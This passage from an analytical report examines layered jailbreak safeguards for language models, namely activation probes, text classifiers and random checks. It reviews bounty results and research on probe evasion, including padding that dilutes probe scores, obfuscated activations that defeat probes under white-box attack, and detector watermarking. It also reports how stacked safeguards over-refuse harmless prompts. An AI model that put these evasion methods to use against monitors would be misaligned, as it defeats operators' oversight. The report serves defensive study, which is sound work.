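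Discovery times don't establish which system is hardest to break. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out that the quickest discovery took longer for the production system than for any other. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. Discoveries took 33 hours on average for the gate made of two text classifiers, slightly longer than the production system's 30. For the single exchange classifier, one tester needed 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Testers reported these times themselves.

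The conditions also changed between bounties:

- **Protected models.** The oldest safeguards protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems Claude Opus 4, and the production system Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that refuses more by itself makes its safeguards look better. The team thinks this had little effect on the comparison between the two oldest systems, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.
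- **Questions.** Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their grading lists, for practice.
- **Bounties.** For the same two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum payment to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and reduced them for narrower ones.

Practice material should make vulnerabilities easier to find. The new payments might reduce the number found, if testers whose strategy answers six questions keep working on it instead of submitting it. It isn't clear which effect was larger. The fairest comparison is between the two systems tested under the new rules. Testers found five vulnerabilities in one system and a single vulnerability in the other, though the two systems protected different models.

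Strictness could also explain part of that difference. The production system refused 0.050% of traffic and the gate made of two text classifiers refused 0.036%, although the two figures come from traffic to different models. A system that refuses more usually catches more attacks, with or without a probe.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its original classifiers. The count covers all production queries, including any real attacks, so the rate for harmless ones may be slightly lower. The choice of baseline matters more. The team's own comparison used a version of the older design that refused 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that rate is 32%.

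### What the result says about each layer

The testers had API access, so they or their programs could send text to the model and receive text back. They didn't have a copy of Claude, so they couldn't supply raw embeddings or run a search on the activations. They also couldn't see the probe's score, so when a harmful answer came back, they couldn't tell whether the probe had passed the exchange or the combined score had been too low.

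Anthropic doesn't say which of these happened with the one high-risk vulnerability. The right repair depends on the cause, because a better text classifier wouldn't have helped if the probe never escalated the exchange, and a lower escalation threshold wouldn't have helped if the classifier had the full exchange and misjudged it. It is also not known how many of the failed attempts the classifiers stopped and how many the model refused by itself.

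Still, in this design, a low failure rate for the whole system implies that joint failures are rare. The system fails whenever the probe does not escalate an attack and the model gives a harmful answer, so a low failure rate means that the probe rarely missed attacks that would have worked. The attacks that the text classifier would also have missed are a subset of these, so they must be rare too. With a parallel veto, a low failure rate would not show that the probe works, because a good text classifier could block the attacks the probe missed.

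The inference applies only to strategies broad enough to count as high-risk, and only to the kinds of attack that testers tried. Within those limits, it suggests that Anthropic's probe is much more robust than the one Alotaibi and Ahmed used to protect Vicuna, which failed even against prompts aimed at the unprotected model. It doesn't show how well Anthropic's probe would hold up against someone who could search for inputs that lower its score.

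Anthropic could measure the joint miss rate directly by running the text classifier afterwards on every red-team exchange that the probe had passed. This would cost little compared with the bounty and would show how many of the probe's misses a parallel veto would have caught.

Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that probes are "harder to fool" because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. The bounty results are consistent with this, but they are a weak test because participants couldn't see the probe's score. Bailey and colleagues deliberately attacked probes and reduced the recall of some to zero. The claim may well hold for attackers who can only type into a chat window, but not for those who have the model's weights.

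### Stronger attackers than the bounty testers

A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Testers in the bounty for the gate made of two text classifiers found none in 569,000 queries, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The team also thanks government institutes in the UK and the US, and the research group FAR.AI, for attacking "various versions" of its safeguards, but it reports no expert result for the version with the probe. The failure to find a universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on that version is therefore not strong evidence that none exists.

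Automated attackers have since improved. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached that goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. A security estimate based on 1,736 hours of human work is therefore an outdated measure of what a well-equipped attacker can do.

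An internal red team has the weights and the probe, so unlike outsiders, it could also test an attack on the activations and the text together.

### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini as successful. They also write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite research arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

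An activation probe can be well worth running even if an attacker can search for prompts that evade it. Most people who ask a chatbot for malware don't run such a search, and a probe catches many of them at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model that reads every prompt.

The warning still matters for pairs of detectors because the techniques include the cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is less relevant to a parallel veto, in which Flash would read every prompt.

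One suggestion is to add safeguards that act on users instead of single prompts. For example, an operator can restrict an account after repeated flags, which limits how many attempts an attacker gets. Anthropic's bounty testers had no reason to fear such restrictions. The operator would have little to act on if an attacker practised on a similar model elsewhere or rarely triggered a flag.

### Safeguards on newer Claude models

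Since Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic has released several models that are more capable and have different safeguards, so the figures for the production system shouldn't be applied to them. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 to the public. It offers the same model with fewer safeguards to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists blocking classifiers for harmful chemical and biological use, and new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and frontier AI development.

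This list sorts the classifiers by subject, and "classifier" can mean either an activation probe or a text classifier. OpenAI, for example, calls its probes activation classifiers. Anthropic's longer description of its cyber safeguards lists classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, but it doesn't mention probes or explain how the detectors are connected. It therefore doesn't show whether an attack on the activations would still be checked by a text classifier.

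Anthropic set the new safeguards to be strict. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, which could be up to a hundred times the production system's 0.05%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and the new safeguards cover more subjects. A trigger is also less disruptive for the user, because Fable 5 passes the question to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which can still answer it.

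This strictness creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The classifiers block many requests that are probably fine, so a harmful request has to look clearly safe to get through. Like the loose escalation threshold for Sonnet 4.5, a wide margin helps mainly against attacks that barely fool a detector.

The published results for these models use several different measures:

- The system card for Fable 5 calls breaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".
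- After a jailbreak of Fable 5 had led to US export controls, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that it blocks that jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September release, reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

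The 99% figure covers a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it resembles a test on a fixed collection. "Critical" is the top level of a five-level scale that Anthropic drafted, which takes into account how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. The statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. None of these results breaks down misses by detector.

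An operator may also have trouble noticing a joint failure after it happens. In June 2026, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general public information. A wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. That is somewhat reassuring, but a review can find only what its methods recognise, and an attack that passes both the probe and the text classifier leaves no flag for a reviewer to follow.

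### How far developers trust activation monitors

Anthropic now has another reason to want monitors that read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that monitoring models through their output and written reasoning may become less effective as they do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

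Anthropic already uses some interpretability tools in production, in monitors that translate activations into readable text. Lindsey cautions that the tools are still too unreliable to serve as the main defence. This assessment doesn't apply directly to the linear probe in front of Sonnet 4.5, which scores content for harm and has been red-teamed separately. The interpretability team is mostly concerned with misbehaviour by the model itself, such as hidden motives that never appear in its text.

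The expected decline of text-based monitoring matters less for jailbreaks, because the harmful answer still has to appear in the text. But if operators respond by shifting their trust from text to activations in general, attackers will gain more from obfuscating activations.

### Failures that need no attacker

Both detectors can also stop working for reasons unrelated to the input. While developing and testing their classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as effective jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier gives no protection if a configuration error keeps it from running. If a probe and a text classifier depend on the same switch or routing rule, one mistake can disable both, however much their outputs differ.

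Anthropic has had a large failure of this general kind. A company risk report disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

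## Defences meant to stop both layers failing together

Obfuscated activations are harder to fix than a classifier disabled by mistake, because the probe is working as designed when it misses them. An operator can switch the classifier back on as soon as someone notices. To counter obfuscated activations, researchers have tried changing how a probe combines its scores, which activations it reads, and how developers train the protected model. An operator can also have a text classifier check some of what the probe lets through.

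Most of these defences only make the probe harder to fool. With a gate, this always helps, because every attack the probe newly flags at least reaches the text classifier. With a parallel veto, it helps only against attacks the text classifier would have missed.

### Pooling that padding cannot dilute

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, measured how easily harmless text dilutes the score of a mean-pooled probe. They used Falcon-Mamba-7B, an open model that carries information forward in a running memory instead of using the attention mechanism found in most language models. Their linear probe scores each prompt once, and a high score triggers a change to the activations that makes the model refuse. (Sending a fixed refusal message worked equally well, so the protection comes from the probe.)

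The mean-pooled probe flagged 81% of prompts when four harmless sentences followed a harmful request, but 6% when eight did. Added text aimed at the probe cut detection from 100% to 0%, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95%.

Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the mean with a harm-weighted pool, which gives each token more weight the higher it scores:

s = Σ wₜ · zₜ, where wₜ = exp(τ · zₜ) / Σₛ exp(τ · zₛ)

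zₜ is the raw score of token t, and a larger τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token document, where 20 harmful tokens score +4 and the rest score −3, the harm-weighted score with τ = 1 is 3.70, close to the score of the harmful passage alone.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the harm-weighted pool flagged every prompt that had evaded the mean, and the median score barely changed, from 46.0 to 45.7. Taking the maximum worked just as well. Added text aimed at the harm-weighted pool itself also failed. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so text placed after a request can't change the scores of the request's tokens, whichever formula pools them.

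Enough padding could still dilute the harm-weighted score. If the document in the example had 100,000 tokens, the score would be −1.74. But harmful prompts on Falcon-Mamba scored so far above the padding that the padding had almost no weight, even with 256 sentences of it.

Bosco and Srinivasan say that their test doesn't cover reworded requests. They also found that a well-known role-play jailbreak, which nobody had adapted to the probe, reduced detection on another model, RWKV-6, from 100% to 0%. If the harmful tokens themselves score low, no pooling rule can recover the signal.

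The mean also recovered once the team lowered its threshold from 0 to about −18. Harmless prompts scored around −23.7, so the new threshold kept false alarms at 1%, and the attacked prompts, with a median of −7.7, were still above it. Much of the fall from 100% to 0% therefore came from a badly placed threshold.

That repair could cause many false alarms. With 256 harmless sentences added, the mean score levelled off near 0, which is roughly what the added sentences score by themselves. A probe with a threshold of −18 would therefore flag those sentences even without a harmful request. The false-positive rate of 1% applies to prompts like the ones used to set the threshold, and the rate may be much higher on other harmless text. The team's detector raised false alarms on 21% of a set of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous.

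### Requiring evidence across a passage

Harm-weighted pooling resists dilution because a few tokens can determine the score. For the same reason, a few alarming words can cause a false positive, for example when a novelist asks for the name of a fictional disease. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to base a probe's score on more evidence without returning to a plain average.

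They started from Anthropic's design, which averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and trains mostly on the highest windows. Their version trains the probe on the average of the eight highest windows. This teaches the probe to give several windows high scores in a harmful exchange and to keep even the eight highest low in a harmless one. They also added a penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges, to discourage isolated spikes. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well tended to make the probe worse, because evidence of harm can be scattered.

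On biology conversations, with Llama 3.1 8B as the protected model, AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.982. The gain was larger at a strict false-positive rate of 1%, where recall improved by 35.55% over earlier probes that can score a response while the model is writing it. The paper calls this a relative gain, but it may be a difference in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain reported beside it is.

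The team tested for false alarms with 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to fix typos, that contained the names of toxins and dangerous pathogens. All the probes did worse on these than on ordinary tests. The new probe's AUROC was higher than that of Anthropic's design by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 points on Qwen3, but long professional conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms.

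The eight-window requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens and all eight can fit in a 23-token passage. In use, the probe relies on a slow moving average that gives each new token a weight of one tenth. If harmless tokens score −3, harmful ones score +4 and the threshold is 0.9 after the sigmoid, this average raises an alarm only after 13 harmful tokens in a row, so a short harmful passage could end before the alarm. The faster average used in earlier probes would raise one after two.

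A fine-tuned text classifier lost about as much accuracy on the innocent keyword prompts as the probes did. Both kinds of detector apparently learn to react to certain words, so an attacker who avoids those words might find both easier to evade.

He, Sel and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They fine-tuned Llama to converse in five simple ciphers. Before the fine-tuning, the model couldn't read the ciphers, and a probe trained only on ordinary text did barely better than guessing. Afterwards, the same probe reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. It could therefore catch content that a text classifier would miss if it hadn't learned the cipher. This matters mainly where customers can fine-tune the protected model. An operator could also block text that no classifier can read.

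None of these tests shows how well the probe would work against obfuscated activations. The team acknowledge that they didn't fully account for attackers who know about the probe and try to defeat it.

### Reading several layers and positions

An attacker only has to lower one score to evade a probe that reads a single layer. JBShield, the detector studied in *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), has almost the same weakness. It computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, each from a single layer, and flags a prompt only if both are high, so lowering either score is enough to evade it.

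Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, uses the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Models tend to refuse when their activations lie along this direction. At several layers and token positions, the detector measures the cosine similarity between the activation and this direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The resulting 15 numbers form a fingerprint of the prompt.

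The detector then measures how unusual the fingerprint is with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the fingerprint, μ is the average fingerprint of a reference group of prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the 15 numbers normally vary together. Suppose there are only two numbers, one from each of two layers, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average at both layers has a distance of 1.03. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average at the first layer and one below at the second has a distance of 4.47, even though each number is just as close to its average, because numbers this strongly correlated rarely move in opposite directions.

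This detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that had defeated JBShield. When attackers knew everything about the new detector, their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Derya and Sunar suggest that the attacker's two aims conflict, because the attack has to suppress refusal to get an answer, and suppressing refusal disturbs the fingerprint. They don't attribute the result to the number of measurements, since Bailey and colleagues had already defeated detectors that applied the same distance to thousands of raw activations.

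If that explanation is right, the protection is strongest against jailbreaks that work by suppressing the refusal direction. The study focuses on one family of automated jailbreaks, which work this way. A persuasive cover story might get the model to answer while producing a more ordinary activation pattern, and such stories can be difficult for text classifiers too.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can also miss many attacks when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch 83% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 58% at 0.1%.

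Derya and Sunar expect text classifiers to miss strings of meaningless characters that trigger a jailbreak. If so, their detector would fill an important gap. The evidence is mixed. The guard model tested by Alotaibi and Ahmed blocked 98 of 100 harmful requests followed by such a string, perhaps because the request itself was still readable.

### Keeping the probe's direction secret

An attacker who trains a copy of an ordinary probe will usually find much the same direction as the original, because both probes learn it from the same model. Aremu and colleagues avoid this with a method they call activation watermarking, in which they choose the direction at random and train the model to use it.

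A secret key generates a random direction for each of several layers. The provider then fine-tunes the protected model so that its activations point along these directions when it writes something harmful, and the opposite way when it writes something harmless. For each response, the training minimises one of two sums:

harmful: Σ (KLₜ − λ · rₜ · cₜ)

harmless: Σ (KLₜ + λ · rₜ · cₜ)

cₜ is the cosine similarity between the activations at token t and the secret directions, added up over the layers. KLₜ measures how far the model's predictions for the next token have moved from the original model's, so it discourages changes in behaviour. rₜ rises from 0 to 1 over the labelled part of the response, because harm often becomes more explicit towards the end, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. To check a response, the provider averages the similarities and compares the result with a threshold.

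The key helps because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. In 4,000 dimensions, two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. Hiding an attack from one key therefore shouldn't hide it from another.

The attacker in this study knows the method and the original model, and has unlimited computing power and unlimited access to the deployed model, but doesn't know the key and never learns whether the detector flagged a response. Prompts that evaded a detector with one key evaded detectors with other keys 37% of the time on average (range 24% to 59%). Attacking four keys at once didn't help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates evaded all four, and 6 of those 16 evaded a fifth.

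At a false-positive rate of 1%, the watermark missed 37% of harmful responses under attack, while the ordinary detectors missed 79% to 93%. But an attacker could do better by ignoring the watermark. Prompts from the same kind of search, made without trying to evade any detector, got past it 68% of the time. If the attacker uses whichever approach works better against each detector, the watermark still misses fewer harmful responses than the others, but the gap is much smaller, at 68% compared with 88% to 93%.

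The assumption about feedback is also a serious restriction. It suits a monitor that silently records suspicious responses for later review, but in a parallel veto, a user can often tell that something blocked the answer and can learn a little about the secret direction from each block. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the detector.

A watermark may miss the same harmful responses as text classifiers, because the model learns which responses to mark from labels. The team describe the method as distilling a text-based monitor into the model's activations. If the monitor that supplied the labels labels some kind of harmful answer as harmless, the model learns to mark it as harmless too.

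The published miss rates also show that the watermark and Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, miss many of the same harmful responses. On jailbreaks not designed to evade any detector, the watermark missed 68% of harmful responses and Qwen3Guard missed 88%, so at least 56% got past both. On another set, the rates were 67% and 77%, so at least 44% got past both. A secret key can't help with responses that barely activate the watermark.

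Running the detector takes almost no compute, but the fine-tuning slightly weakens the model. Scores on seven benchmarks changed by +0.1 to −2.2 percentage points, and programming dropped the most. Replacing a leaked key would mean fine-tuning the model again, since the old key is built into its activations.

### Training the protected model to be easier to monitor

Bailey and colleagues proposed another way of changing the model, called obfuscated adversarial training. The developer trains a probe and freezes it, then repeatedly finds inputs that fool the probe and adjusts the model until the activations for those inputs look harmful again. This training makes the probe harder, but not impossible, to fool.

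A September 2026 analysis examined two small Llama 3.2 models trained this way, each with six probes. The attackers had full access to the model and the probes and could feed in raw embeddings, so the test is a worst case. The thresholds flagged 1% of harmless examples. Each level of effort in this table is twice the one before:

| Attack effort | Detected, 1-billion-parameter model | Detected, 3-billion-parameter model |
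|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 21.7% | 61.7% |
| Second | 1.7% | 35.0% |
| Third | 0% | 13.3% |
| Highest | 0% | 0% |

At the highest level of attack effort, the probes caught none of 60 cases on either model, and the answers scored about 0.81 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. When the attackers ignored the probes and aimed only for a harmful answer, the probes caught every case and the answers scored 0.85. Evading the probes therefore made the answers only slightly less harmful.

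The training changed the models in the intended way. Some of the components it had adjusted wrote a signal strongly aligned with the probes' direction, and removing that signal lowered the probes' scores further. But under strong attacks, the signal was too weak to matter in the smaller model, and the attacks largely suppressed it in the larger one.

Zero detections in 60 cases is a less precise result than it seems, because the cases reuse the same prompts with different starting points. If all 60 were independent, the true detection rate could still be almost 5%. If only 20 were independent, it could be 14%. The analysis also didn't include matching models without the training, so it can't show how much extra effort the training required of attackers.

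Because the answers were harmful, an output classifier might have blocked many of them if it had run in parallel with the probe and either could veto an answer. If the classifier had received only the answers that the probe flagged, it would never have received these.

### Checking a random share of what the probe passes

A gate can avoid that problem without a better probe by sending the text classifier a random sample of the exchanges the probe did not flag. The following figures are calculations, not reported results.

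Suppose the classifier checks a share r of the unflagged exchanges and recognises a share c of the attacks it sees. If an attack always fools the probe, the chance of catching it is zero with an ordinary gate and r · c with random checks. Over n attempts whose outcomes are independent, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − r · c)ⁿ

With r = 5%, the chances are:

| Share of attacks the classifier recognises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
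|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 22% | 72% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker who needs only one answer and gets it on the first attempt has at least a 95.5% chance of going unnoticed. Random checks are much more useful against someone who asks many questions or is still experimenting. After a single detection, the operator can restrict the account, run the classifier on all of its earlier exchanges, and add the attack to the probe's training data. These steps can't take back answers the attacker has already received, and an attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts loses less with each detection.

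Repeated attempts may not be independent, either. The random selection is new each time, but a classifier that misses one version of an attack will probably miss a near copy. In the extreme case, the classifier always or never detects an attacker's method, and the chance of a detection is c · (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ). After 100 attempts, that is 89% if c is 90%, but only 10% if c is 10%. Random checks therefore help mainly against attacks that evade only the probe.

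The extra computation is moderate. The probe in Anthropic's production system escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Checking a random 5% of the rest would add 4.7% of traffic, so the text classifier would process nearly twice as much traffic as before. The operator can run these random checks later, when computing power is cheaper, but a delayed check can't block the answer.

Reviewing the flags may cost more than producing them. The classifier would check about 47,000 of every million exchanges, chosen at random. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, it would raise about 47 false alarms. If the million included 100 attacks that had evaded the probe, and the classifier detects 90% of such attacks, the random checks would catch about four. Most of the flags would be false alarms, so someone would have to review each one before acting on it.

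Even so, those four or five would let the operator estimate how often attacks get past the probe in real use, which is not possible with an ordinary gate.

### What stacking costs harmless users

The simplest precaution is to run more safeguards and let any of them block an exchange, but this also leads to more refusals of harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the effect on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts, counting a refusal whenever the user got no answer, whether a safeguard or the model was responsible. Vicuna refused 8 of the prompts without any safeguards. When the team tested the seven safeguards one at a time, 60 prompts were refused in at least one test. When they ran all seven together, 83 were refused.

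The safeguards wrongly refused some of the same prompts, which should have kept the total down. In separate tests, 60 prompts were refused at least once, compared with the 81 expected if the refusals had been independent. But the assembled stack also refused 23 prompts that were answered in every separate test. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these refusals to the system prompt and the majority vote acting together.

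The stack did even worse on 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to reveal excessive refusals. It refused 398 of them (99.5%), compared with the 90% expected from the separate tests and 16% for Vicuna alone. These prompts are much more likely than ordinary traffic to cause false alarms, so the figures don't predict what most users would experience.

A probe threshold set on ordinary text guarantees little about how often the probe will block other text. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each probe to block 1% of 805 general instructions, but the middle-layer probe added 18 refusals on the 100 JailbreakBench prompts. The 1% false-positive rates reported for harm-weighted pooling, segment-based probes and watermarking could rise in the same way on harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

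A veto made only of a probe and a text classifier would avoid the interactions, so its refusals would be those of the two detectors combined. The probe and the guard model, each used alone, added 18 refusals of harmless prompts to Vicuna's 8. Using both would bring the total to 26 if they blocked the same prompts, and to 44 if they blocked entirely different ones. Adding the probe to the guard model could therefore cause up to 18 more refusals, even though the probe blocked none of the 300 prompts aimed at it.
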